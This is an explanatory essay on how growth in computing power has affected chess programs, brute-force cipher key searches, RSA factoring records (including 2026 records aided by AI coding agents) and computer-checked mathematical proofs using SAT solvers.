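| Chess with 8 pieces | 3.8 × 10^16 | 1.3% of positions | 5 × 10^14 |
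| Chess, whole game | about 10^44 | Unsolved | – |

Checkers and Othello give a very rough idea of what a proof for chess would take. In both games, the search examined between 4,000 and 15,000 times the square root of the number of positions. At 10,000 times the square root, a search of chess would examine 10^26 positions, nearly 70 million times as many as the Othello search. That is 26 doublings, which would take a little over 40 years at the average growth in computing per dollar since 1959, or about 160 years at the 12% a year that Coyle and Hampton found for processors running many tasks. Two games are not much evidence, and chess is probably harder than this suggests, since players don't have to capture and pieces stay on the board for longer.

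### Playing chess well

A program can play chess well without proving anything. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Scientific American that the checkers solver was dumb compared with the best chess programs, which combine fast search with rules of thumb from human play.

Alex Bernstein's program was the first to play complete games of chess. It ran in 1957 on an IBM 704, as Samuel's did. It picked seven plausible moves in each position and looked four ply ahead, examining about 2,800 positions in eight minutes, or six a second. Looking at all 30 or so legal moves in each position would have taken about 40 hours a move. Bernstein's method could miss the best move because it might not be among the seven.

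Alpha-beta pruning removed much of the reason for this compromise. With ideal move ordering, a full four-ply search with 30 legal moves per position needs to score only about 1,800 final positions, fewer than the 2,401 that Bernstein's program scored. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin at Northwestern University switched to a full-width search, which considers every legal move, in their program Chess 4.0. By 1977 a successor played so well that David Levy, a Scottish master who had bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, decided it was time for a serious match. Levy won the match in 1978.

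After that, full-width programs improved largely by getting faster. Belle, which reached master level in the early 1980s, examined 160,000 positions a second. Deep Thought, built by students at Carnegie Mellon University, examined about 700,000 in 1988. IBM hired some of the students to build Deep Blue, which had 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 but lost the match. An improved version won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5.

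Deep Blue was about 34 million times as fast as Bernstein's program, a gain of 25 doublings in 40 years, or one every 19 months. With ideal pruning and 35 moves per position, that gain lets a program search just under ten plies deeper. In three minutes Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions, or about 13 plies under the same assumptions, which was enough to beat the best human player.

### What tenfold more computing power buys

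Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A given difference in rating always means the same expected score. A player rated 200 points higher, for example, should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a point. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that the program Stockfish had a rating of 3547 in July 2021. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, which is 665 points lower. A player that far behind should score about 2%. The comparison is loose because programs now earn their ratings against each other.

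Thompson and his co-authors wanted to know how much of such progress came from computing power. They collected records of chess programs from Bernstein's to Komodo 13.1, which played in the 2019 computer world championship. Until 2006 the Elo ratings came from games against people, and after that from games between programs. The researchers measured computing power in positions examined per second and fitted a straight line to the ratings plotted against the logarithm of that number.

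Among 31 programs, each tenfold increase in computing power went with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. This trend accounted for 88% of the variation in their ratings. It is roughly what would be expected from the arithmetic of search, since each tenfold gain in speed adds about 1.3 plies with ideal pruning. A steady gain in playing strength therefore requires exponential growth in computing power.

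Thompson and colleagues did the same for four other fields:

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
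| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The data are best for chess, Go and the weather. For protein folding, only five of about 200 papers reviewed gave enough information to work out how much computing the researchers had used. The oil study was meant to cover four companies, but three were dropped, two for lack of data and one because its figures looked unreliable. The 85% for BP applies only to what remained after the trend over time was removed to account for easy oil running out.

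Some of the paper's totals are inconsistent. It gives the growth in the computing power of chess programs as a factor of 10^8 in one place and a factor of 140 in another. The larger figure fits its growth rate of 38% a year.

### Did computing power cause the gains?

Chess programs also got better methods during the decades in which they got faster machines. If both improved steadily, a line fitted to computing power alone would include the gains from better methods. For example, if a tenfold increase in speed really added 150 points, and programmers found improvements worth another 92 points in the time speed took to grow tenfold, the line would show 242 points per tenfold increase and still fit very well. A line fitted to the calendar year would probably fit well too, although the date itself has no effect on a program's strength.

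Thompson and colleagues answer mainly with experiments from each field. The US weather service, for instance, runs its current computer for longer to test whether a faster one would improve its forecasts. They admit that chess programmers may have tested this less carefully since 1997, because their computers have become cheaper and they have less need to justify the budget. They also point out that organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on bigger machines, which would make little sense if the machines didn't help.

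Both arguments are good evidence that computing power helps, but neither shows how much of the past improvement it produced, which is what the 88% seems to measure. The paper's conclusion partly concedes this by crediting computing power together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

They also ran a stricter test in an appendix, checking whether unusually large jumps in computing power went with unusually large jumps in performance, instead of comparing levels. This removes any steady trend. In Go the effect held up well, at 209 points per tenfold increase. In chess it fell to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and explained only 3% of the variation. For weather, the effect was statistically significant only for forecasts three days ahead.

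The chess result is too noisy to be conclusive, although it looks damaging. The typical error in that regression is more than 1,700 Elo points, most of the gap between a beginner and Stockfish. The test also measures only immediate effects, while programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

A better check uses the Deep Blue team's planning assumption that each tenfold increase in speed adds about 200 rating points. At that rate, speed growing 38% a year from 1957 to 2019 would account for about 1,700 of the roughly 2,300 points chess programs gained, or three-quarters. That is probably an upper limit, since extra speed tends to add less once a program already searches very far ahead.

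## Secret keys and large numbers

Chess programs gained faster machines and better methods in the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The effect of faster machines is easier to see in cryptography. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and someone without the key can always try every possible one. The designers fix the size of that search in advance by choosing the key's length.

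Success is also easy to check, because the right key turns the scrambled message back into readable text. For RSA, a cipher that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, anyone can test a claimed factor with a single division, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*. But the records depend on how much people were willing to spend, so the cost of each search matters as much as its size.

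### The 56-bit key

In 1977 the US National Bureau of Standards adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed. Its 56-bit key has 7.2 × 10^16 possible values. That year the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* that this was too few. They described a $20 million machine with a million special-purpose chips, each testing one key per microsecond. It would try every key in 20 hours and find the right one in 10 on average. If it ran constantly for five years, each key it found would cost about $5,000. The bureau disputed the estimate, and nobody publicly built the machine.

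In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 building a smaller machine to search for DES keys. Its 1,800 or so special-purpose chips tested about 90 billion keys a second. That July it took 56 hours to find the key in a public contest, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. A year earlier, volunteers using thousands of ordinary computers had needed 96 days to find a DES key.

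One graphics card can now do the same job. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, can perform up to about 10^14 operations a second on 32-bit numbers. If testing a key takes 1,000 operations, the card can test 10^11 keys a second, slightly more than the EFF's machine. An average search would take about 100 hours and use roughly $10 of electricity.

| Machine | Keys per second | Price in 2025 dollars | Average search | Keys per second per dollar |
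|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's design, 1977 | 10^12 | $106 million | 10 hours | 9,400 |
| EFF machine, 1998 | 9 × 10^10 | $490,000 | 4.6 days | 180,000 |
| RTX 5090, 2025 (estimate) | 10^11 | $2,000 | 4.2 days | 5 × 10^7 |

From the first row to the last, speed per dollar doubled about once every four years, compared with every 20 months for general arithmetic. The growth was slower mainly because the two older machines used chips that did nothing but test keys. The 1977 price was also only an estimate on paper.

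A fairer comparison is with the ordinary computers that volunteers used in 1997, which each tested roughly half a million keys a second. If a typical one cost $2,000, or about $4,000 in 2025 dollars, the RTX 5090 tests some 400,000 times as many keys per dollar, a doubling every 18 months. The EFF's chips tested about 1,500 times as many keys per dollar as those computers, but that was a one-off gain from specialisation.

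### Why 128-bit keys stay out of reach

Many ciphers now use keys of at least 128 bits, 72 more than DES. A 128-bit key has 2^72 (about 4.7 × 10^21) times as many possible values as a DES key. A billion RTX 5090s would need about 10^11 years to try them all, nearly eight times the age of the universe.

Even specialised chips would be too slow to search all 128-bit keys. The machines that run Bitcoin compute about 10^21 hashes a second, and computing a hash takes roughly as much work as testing a key. If they could test keys at that rate, they would try every DES key in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, every 80-bit key in 20 minutes, and every 128-bit key in 11 billion years.

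Waiting for faster computers doesn't help much either. Even if energy limits allowed computing power per dollar to keep doubling every 20 months, a budget that covers a DES search today would not cover a 128-bit search for another 120 years.

### Factoring without trying every factor

An RSA user publishes a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the user's messages. RSA-260, a 260-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a challenge, has two prime factors of 130 digits each. There are about 3 × 10^127 primes of that length, so trying them one by one is far less feasible than searching for a 128-bit key.

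Faster methods look for two squares, a² and b², whose difference is a multiple of N. This difference equals (a − b)(a + b), so N's two prime factors must divide it. If one prime divides a − b and the other divides a + b, the largest number that divides both a − b and N is one of the primes, and a computer can find it almost instantly.

Take N = 1,817. The first few squares above it leave these differences:

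- 43² − 1,817 = 32 = 2^5
- 44² − 1,817 = 119 = 7 × 17
- 45² − 1,817 = 208 = 2^4 × 13
- 46² − 1,817 = 299 = 13 × 23
- 47² − 1,817 = 392 = 2^3 × 7^2

None of the differences is a square, but 32 × 392 = 12,544, which is 112². So a can be 43 × 47 = 2,021 and b can be 112. Then a − b is 1,909, and the largest number that divides both 1,909 and 1,817 is 23, so 1,817 = 23 × 79.

Mathematicians call each useful line of this kind a relation. A product is a square if every prime appears in it an even number of times, so a program only has to record whether each prime's count in a relation is odd or even. It then looks for a set of relations in which every prime's total count is even. Once it has more relations than primes, such a set must exist. Sometimes both factors of N divide the same bracket, and the program has to try another set.

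No particular relation is essential, so a program can skip unpromising candidates and still succeed if it collects enough relations from the others.

### The number field sieve

Cook (2025), in *Factoring RSA100*, describes the number field sieve as the fastest algorithm for numbers of more than about 100 digits. It collects and combines relations in five stages:

1. The program chooses two polynomials that suit N. Each candidate in the search then produces two numbers, and a good choice of polynomials keeps both small, because small numbers are more likely to split entirely into small primes. For RSA-155, factored in 1999, the chosen pair gave about 13.5 times as many relations as a random pair would have.
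2. The program sieves for candidates whose two numbers both split completely. Every seventh candidate in a row is divisible by 7, for example, so the program can mark these at regular intervals without dividing each one.
3. It removes duplicates and useless relations, and arranges the rest in a huge grid of zeros and ones, called a matrix.
4. It finds sets of rows in which the odd counts cancel.
5. It turns one of those sets into two squares and extracts the factors.

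Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 in this way in September 2026. According to kjfriedo's summary of Lu's technical account, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct. The final matrix had about 656 million rows, nearly 100 times as many as the matrix for RSA-155.

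Sieving is easy to divide among machines, since each can work on its own range of candidates. The matrix stage is harder to divide because the machines have to keep exchanging results.

The running time grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. The full formula contains a correction that shrinks towards zero as N grows, and nobody knows its exact size for practical numbers. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two numbers of similar length than for predicting a time in hours.

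In a key search, one more decimal digit multiplies the work by ten. By this formula, one more digit adds about 18% to the work of factoring a 100-digit number, 10% at 260 digits and only 6% at 617 digits, the length of a 2048-bit number. The extra digit adds so little work because the sieve only has to split numbers shorter than N. When N grows from 1024 to 2048 bits, these numbers become only about two-thirds longer. This is also why RSA keys have to be much longer than ordinary cipher keys.

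### The factoring records

RSA Laboratories published its first challenge numbers in 1991 and ended the contest in 2007, but people have kept factoring numbers from the list. Some are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits, so RSA-768 is smaller than RSA-240.

LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* lists no new record between RSA-768 in December 2009 and RSA-240 in December 2019. Factoring RSA-768 took the equivalent of 2,000 years on one 2.2-gigahertz core, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. Schneier's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) gives 2,700 core-years for RSA-250, with 2,450 for sieving and 250 for the matrix. The RSA-250 record stood for six and a half years until Lu broke it. Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke Lu's record 16 days later.

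| Number | Bits | Date | Work reported | Work by the formula (RSA-768 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 12, 2009 | about 2,000 core-years | 1 |
| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2, 2019 | about 900 core-years | 2.3 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 28, 2020 | about 2,700 core-years | 6 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 3, 2026 | about 4,900 GPU-days (13.5 GPU-years) | 16 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 19, 2026 | about 30 GPU-years | 41 |
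| RSA-270 | 895 | November 12, 2026 | not published | 40 |

RSA-270, which Lu also factored, was not a record because it is one bit shorter than RSA-896.

The formula fits neighbouring records fairly well. It predicts that RSA-250 takes 2.7 times as much work as RSA-240, and the reported figures differ by a factor of three. For RSA-260 and RSA-896, it predicts a factor of 2.6, and the reported GPU-years differ by a factor of 2.2.

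Repeating an old factoring record is another way to measure progress. Factoring RSA-100 took a few days in 1991 on a MasPar computer that cost $500,000, or around $1.25 million today. Cook factored it again in about 23 minutes, and in January 2026 a programmer did it in just under five minutes on a graphics card with a list price of $749. If "a few days" means three, speed per dollar rose by a factor of about 1.4 million in 35 years, doubling about every 20 months. That gain reflects better software as well as better chips, and the calculation leaves out the price of the rest of the computer.

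### Faster chips, AI-written code and idle machines

Faster processor cores contributed little to the records of 2019 and 2020. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2021) reported the first of these records in *Factoring RSA-240 and computing discrete logarithms in a 240-digit prime field*. They estimated that, compared with RSA-768, better algorithms had made the calculation three to four times as fast, while faster cores had contributed a factor of only 1.25 to 1.67. Together these give a gain of 3.75 to 6.7. The table implies a gain of about five, since RSA-240 needed 2.3 times as much work by the formula but took less than half as many core-years. Counting by core leaves out the benefit of having more cores on a chip in 2019 than in 2009.

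The 2026 records came mainly from moving the same method to graphics chips (GPUs). Lu heavily modified CADO-NFS, the open-source program used to factor RSA-250, and ran both the sieving and the matrix stage on GPUs. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation. By that estimate, each GPU did the work of about 600 of the cores used for RSA-250.

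According to kjfriedo's summary, Lu estimated that the computing cost about $414,000 at a market price of $3.50 per GPU-hour, and that sieving cost about a tenth as much as it would have with the best earlier public method. Sieving took 3,813 of the GPU-days, so without that saving the whole job would have cost around $3.3 million. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors would have only about doubled between the two records, at the 12% a year that Coyle and Hampton found for whole-number programs.

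Suitable GPUs had been on sale for years, and researchers had run part of the sieve on one more than a decade earlier. The main obstacle was probably the work of rewriting and tuning a complicated program. AI coding agents did much of that work in 2026. Cognition's agent, Devin, helped Lu write and optimise the GPU code, choose settings and organise the computation. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) also reports factoring the number "with Claude", Anthropic's model, which helped adapt CADO-NFS to GPUs. Scientific American initially reported that Lu had apparently used no AI and guessed that he had tested primes at random, but Lu's own account superseded both statements a few days later.

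Nobody has measured how much effort the agents saved, because no similar team did the same work without them. Lu also had experience with large factoring searches, and other people were already adapting factoring programs to GPUs. In July 2026, Heinrichs and Januszewski reported in *cuda-mpqs* that they had factored the 512-bit RSA-155 entirely on GPUs with the quadratic sieve, an older method. A human team could probably have made the same improvements, but with more effort and perhaps years later.

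Using idle GPUs made these calculations cheaper but did not reduce the computation they required. Lu ran the job on GPUs that Cognition could not use for anything else at the time. Lu described it as having no marginal cost, but a busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one. If each GPU used a kilowatt, including cooling, the job consumed about 118,000 kilowatt-hours, worth perhaps $10,000. Renting the GPUs would have cost about 40 times as much. Weis also used idle GPUs, up to 2,048 at once over 10 days. At Lu's hourly rate, renting GPUs for the RSA-896 calculation would have cost about $900,000.

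### 1024-bit and 2048-bit keys

Factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, according to the formula. That suggests roughly 900 GPU-years, or $28 million at Lu's hourly rate. An owner of 10,000 similar GPUs would need about a month if the work divided perfectly among them. The true figure could be higher, because the matrix would have about nine times as many rows as RSA-260's, and the matrix stage does not divide well.

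This is too expensive for most criminals but affordable for a government or a large technology company. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports Weis's view that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of data-centre GPUs. Nobody has publicly factored a 1024-bit challenge number, but the published costs are a good reason to stop using keys of that size. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to make these attacks cheaper.

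The usual minimum today is a 2048-bit key. On December 1, 2026, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* listed RSA-2048 as unbroken and estimated that breaking it would take about 3.5 × 10^10 times as much work as breaking RSA-896. The formula above gives the same figure. At the speed of Weis's calculation, that is about 10^12 GPU-years, which would cost nearly 300 years of the world's economic output at Lu's rate.

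Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, gives a lower estimate. He rates RSA-260 as about as hard to break as a 74-bit cipher key and a 2048-bit number as about as hard as a 107-bit key, which makes the larger number roughly 10^10 times as hard. The formula gives a ratio of 9 × 10^10. The two estimates differ by about three doublings of computing speed. Going from RSA-896 to a 2048-bit number would take about 35 doublings, or 58 years at one doubling every 20 months and more than 200 years at the recent rate for ordinary processors.

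Key owners can also stay ahead of attackers by using longer keys. Going from 1024 to 2048 bits makes the owner's slowest calculation take about eight times as long with ordinary multiplication methods, while factoring the key takes about a billion times as much work.

These estimates assume that the number field sieve remains the best method. A better algorithm could make them obsolete, and a large enough quantum computer could factor such numbers far faster than any ordinary machine. No existing quantum computer is nearly large enough, but the US standards agency NIST plans to deprecate 2048-bit RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035.

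## Mathematical proofs by checking every case

Many theorems state that a certain kind of map, colouring or grid does not exist. Since 1976 mathematicians have proved several of them by having computers check every case. When such a search finds nothing, the result is harder to check than a claimed factor of a large number, because there is no answer to test.

Theorems proved by checking every case often concern infinitely many objects. To make the search finite, a mathematician first proves that any counterexample, however large, would lead to one of a limited number of cases. Many of these usually differ only by a swap of colours or a reflection, so the computer needs to check only one from each such group. The computer then rules out the remaining cases and ideally leaves a certificate, a record that others can check without repeating the search.

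### Two colours and nine numbers

If someone colours every positive whole number red or blue, some three equally spaced numbers, such as 2, 5 and 8, will share a colour. There are infinitely many ways to colour all the numbers, but the proof needs only the numbers from 1 to 9, which have 2^9 = 512 colourings.

Swapping the two colours makes no difference, so the proof can assume that 5 is red. Then 4 and 6 cannot both be red, because 4, 5 and 6 are equally spaced. Reversing the order of the nine numbers exchanges 4 and 6 and leaves 5 in place, so only two cases remain:

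- **4 and 6 are blue.** To avoid a blue 2, 4, 6, the number 2 must be red. To avoid a blue 4, 6, 8, the number 8 must be red. But then 2, 5 and 8 are all red.
- **4 is red and 6 is blue.** Since 4 and 5 are red, 3 must be blue. Since 3 and 6 are blue, 9 must be red. With 5 and 9 red, both 1 and 7 must be blue. With 6 and 7 blue, 8 must be red, and with 5 and 8 red, 2 must be blue. But then 1, 2 and 3 are all blue.

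Nine numbers are therefore always enough, but eight are not, because 1, 2, 5 and 6 can be red and the other four blue. The two cases above are a certificate, since a reader can check each step without trying all 512 colourings.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie, a recent London graduate, asked whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that neighbouring countries differ. Appel and Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, proved in 1976 that they are.

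If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries. Mathematicians call a group of countries reducible if it cannot appear in that smallest map, because replacing it with something simpler would give a smaller map that still needs five colours. They call a set of groups unavoidable if every relevant map contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set of reducible groups proves the four colour theorem, because the smallest map would have to contain one of those groups, but none of them can appear in it.

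In 1879, Alfred Kempe tried to prove that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map. He checked only four cases, in which a country has two, three, four or five neighbours. His argument failed for five neighbours, but nobody pointed out the mistake for 11 years. Appel and Haken replaced his four cases with 1,482 larger groups of countries.

The computer time needed to test a group grew about fourfold with each extra country in the ring around it. Experts expected some groups to have rings of 18 countries. Appel and Haken estimated that each of these would take more than 100 hours, so a thousand would take over 11 years. They spent most of their effort finding an unavoidable set with smaller rings. The largest rings in the final set had 14 countries, which made those groups about 256 times faster to test than groups with rings of 18. Bellenot writes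 in *Color My World* that they also gave up on any group that took more than 90 minutes on an IBM 360 or 30 minutes on an IBM 370. In all, they used 1,200 hours on three computers and analysed about 10,000 further arrangements by hand.

### The projective plane of order 10

A finite projective plane is a set of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. In a plane of order n, each line has n + 1 points, and there are n² + n + 1 points and the same number of lines. The plane of order 2 has seven points and seven lines. A plane of order 10 would have 111 of each, so a 111-by-111 grid could represent it, with a 1 wherever a line passes through a point and a 0 elsewhere. There are about 10^3,709 ways to fill such a grid.

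Earlier mathematicians had proved that a plane of order 10 would have to contain one of a few patterns. The hardest pattern to rule out can start in 66 essentially different ways (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2020, *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*). Clement Lam's team at Concordia University in Montreal eliminated 21 of these by argument. The team extended the other 45 into about 640,000 partly filled grids and showed by computer that none could be completed.

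*The Non-existence of Finite Projective Planes of Order 10* (Lam, Thiel and Swiercz, 1989) reports that five VAX computers at Concordia handled the easier starting cases, but eight others needed a CRAY supercomputer. Science News reported that the last part would have taken more than 100 years on the team's own machine. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, ran it over two years in a CRAY's idle time. Nobody recorded the running time, but estimates range from 2,000 to 3,000 hours.

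The run seemed to finish in November 1988. In *The Search for a Finite Projective Plane of Order 10*, Lam (1991) recounts that the team then found a grid that had been too large for the program, and later a second one. The team finished both by the end of January 1989.

### How a SAT solver works

Lam's team had to write its own search programs. Mathematicians now often translate a problem into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula can be made true. For the nine-number puzzle, each number gets a variable that is true if the number is red. Each of the 16 equally spaced triples gives two rules, called clauses, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue. The solver looks for values of the nine variables that satisfy all 32 clauses.

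If a clause has only one way left to be satisfied, the solver has to take it. Programmers call this unit propagation. In the puzzle, once 4 and 5 are red, unit propagation determines the color of every other number and leads to a contradiction. When no clause forces a choice, the solver guesses a value for one of the variables.

At each dead end, the solver traces which choices caused the contradiction and adds a new clause that forbids that combination. In the puzzle, the clause would forbid coloring both 4 and 5 red. In a larger problem, the same pair might otherwise come up again with millions of combinations of other choices, and the new clause rules them all out at once. The search ends when the solver finds a solution or reaches a contradiction without having made any guesses.

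The learned clauses, in order, form the certificate. To test a clause, a checking program assumes it is false and follows the choices this forces. If they lead to a contradiction, the clause is sound. The checker doesn't need to search, so it can be far simpler than the solver. The usual certificate format also has steps that justify removing symmetric copies.

### Splitting the work

A solver that learns from dead ends works mostly in sequence, because each new clause builds on earlier ones. In 2011 Marijn Heule and others introduced cube-and-conquer, which splits the problem before solving it. A cube is a list of assumptions, such as "5 is red and 4 is blue". One program tries setting variables to true and to false, measures how much each choice simplifies the formula, and branches on the most useful variable. It keeps branching until every part looks easy. Ordinary solvers then work on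 the parts, which are independent and can run on thousands of cores at once. A separate short proof confirms that the cubes cover every possibility.

Splitting a problem into parts badly can increase the total computing time. Heule and Scheucher (2024) estimated in *Happy Ending* that one geometry problem would take about 1,000 hours on a single core without splitting. A standard splitting program would have raised the total to about 10,000 hours, while their own split reduced it to 231 hours.

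### Triples, sums and hexagons

A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether all the positive whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains such a triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that they cannot. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided this way, but adding 7,825 makes it impossible.

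There are more than 10^2,355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers with two colours, but the program didn't need to consider most of the numbers. If a number belongs to only one triple, it can always be coloured last, in a colour that keeps the triple from being all one colour. The program therefore dropped both the number and the triple, and repeated this step until 3,745 numbers were left. Better rules for splitting the problem into cases also reduced the estimated work from 300,000 core-hours to 35,000.

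*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) solved a similar problem about sums. The task is to colour the numbers from 1 to n with five colours so that a, b and c never all share a colour when a + b = c. Heule proved that this is possible for n = 160 but not for n = 161. Five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, so the formula included extra clauses that kept only one arrangement of each colouring.

In work on the empty hexagon problem, Heule and Scheucher proved that any 30 points on a flat surface, no three of them in a line, include six that form a convex hexagon (one with no dents) with no other point inside. Points can be placed in infinitely many ways, but the answer depends only on whether the path through each set of three turns left or right. Thirty points have 4,060 sets of three, so the problem can be written as a finite formula with a yes-or-no variable for each set. The first version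 of the formula would have taken about 1,000 core-years to solve. A more compact formula and a better way of splitting the problem into parts reduced this to about two.

| Result | Parts solved separately | Solving time | Machines | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | 1 million | 35,000 hours | 800 cores for two days | 200 terabytes |
| Schur number five, 2017 | 10.3 million | 123,000 hours | 1,200 cores for under three days | 2,000 terabytes |
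| Empty hexagon, 2024 | 312,418 | 17,300 hours | 1,000 rented machines | 180 terabytes |

The hours for Schur number five are not quite comparable with the others, because two copies of the solver shared each core.

A search that finds an example leaves much less to check than one that must rule out every case. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) gives five lists that together contain every whole number from 1 to 207. No list contains two different numbers and their sum, which a short program can confirm by checking 10,609 sums. This refutes a 1952 conjecture that 196 was the limit for five lists. Proving that five lists cannot reach 208 would take an exhaustive search.

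Computers can also use symmetry to count cases far too numerous to list. The ninth Dedekind number is the number of rules with nine yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output in which changing an input from no to yes never changes the output from yes to no. With two inputs, A and B, there are six such rules: always yes, always no, A, B, "A and B", and "A or B". With nine inputs there are about 3 × 10^41.

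*A computation of the ninth Dedekind Number* (Jäkel, 2023) built these rules from 7,828,354 pairs of five-input rules, which symmetry reduced to 9,919 kinds. The same method computed the eighth Dedekind number in about three seconds on one Nvidia A100 graphics chip.

When Doug Wiedemann found the eighth Dedekind number, he wrote that he could not see how to test it. Pawelski and Szepietowski therefore prepared a test for the ninth before anyone had computed it. In *Divisibility properties of Dedekind numbers* (2023), they proved that the ninth must leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 210, and the value Jäkel later computed does.

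### The same searches decades later

Mathematicians have repeated several of these searches on newer machines:

| Search | Earlier time | Later time |
|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 1,200 hours on three computers, 1976 | About 3 hours 20 minutes on one workstation, 1996 |
| Hardest part of the order-10 plane | 27 months on a VAX and 3 months on a CRAY, 1989 | 24 months of core time, 2020 |
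| Any 17 points contain a convex hexagon | 1,500 hours, 2006 | 8.53 seconds, 2024 |

The computing times for the two four-colour proofs differ by a factor of about 360, but the later proof also required less checking. *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1996) needed only 633 groups of countries. Appel and Haken's 1,200 hours probably also included many experiments that did not go into the final proof.

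For the order-10 plane, core time hardly changed, although a modern core is much faster than a VAX or a CRAY of the 1980s. Bright and colleagues used general-purpose SAT solvers, which must have done far more computation than the CRAY program. Special-purpose code was not always fast either, since a 2011 search that used it took 27 months of core time. Cheap processors made the biggest practical difference. Most of the 2020 search took about 16 hours because it ran on 960 cores at once.

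The computing time for the convex hexagon problem, which allows points inside the hexagon, fell by a factor of about 630,000 in 18 years. The first SAT-based proofs cut it to a few hours, and later work cut it to ten minutes and then to seconds. Processor clock speeds barely rose over those years, so nearly all of the gain came from better formulas and solvers. An experiment that ran old and new solvers on old and new computers separates the effects of software and hardware more carefully.

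### Proofs that nobody can read

In December 1988 the New York Times asked about Lam's result, "Is a Math Proof a Proof If No One Can Check It?" Walsh's *Lam's problem* lists the article among the reactions to the proof. Critics complain that nobody can be sure such proofs are correct and, separately, that they do not explain why the theorem is true.

It was reasonable to doubt that the early proofs were correct. *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* gives two ways the four-colour proof could fail: a mistake in the human reasoning or a fault in every computer that ran the program. Robertson and colleagues considered a consistent computer fault far less likely than a human slip in the same amount of case-checking. They had tried to read the original proof but soon gave up, partly because the section meant for checking by hand was so complicated. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, found an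 error in that section, which Appel and Haken corrected. In 2005 Georges Gonthier produced a version that could be verified by a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. According to *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020), this removed all remaining doubt.

The order-10 search shows why certificates matter. In eight of the 45 starting cases, Bright and colleagues counted a different number of partly filled grids than Lam's team had, and their total also differed from the 2011 search's. All three searches reached the same conclusion, but nobody can trace the discrepancies because the older code and data are lost. Bright's 2020 search produced about 120 terabytes of certificates, which a checker confirmed in 33,000 core-hours, about twice the solving time.

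Proof checking has become faster relative to solving. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), a solver took 508 days of processor time to recreate the Pythagorean triples proof, and a checker that had itself been proved correct took 2,608 days to verify it. For the empty hexagon, a similarly trustworthy checker ran on a second core and kept up with the solver, so the 180-terabyte proof did not have to be stored.

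A certificate shows only that the formula has no solution, so someone still has to show that the formula represents the theorem. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) lists what a reader must trust, which is the translation into logic, the program that carries it out, and the checker. For the Pythagorean triples, the translation program was only 19 lines long, so a person could read it. The hexagon formula was much harder to justify, and Heule and Scheucher's published argument left gaps. In *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) filled those gaps using Lean, another proof assistant, and ran the whole search again in about 25,900 hours on different hardware. A sceptic now mainly has to read the definitions and trust a few small, well-tested programs, which requires less trust than most long human proofs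 do.

Certificates do not answer the complaint that these proofs fail to explain why a theorem is true. Heule and colleagues described SAT proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, and they asked whether their theorem has a readable proof. Appel and Haken thought that some important theorems might have only long, computational proofs, in which case mathematicians would have to accept an unreadable proof or have none.

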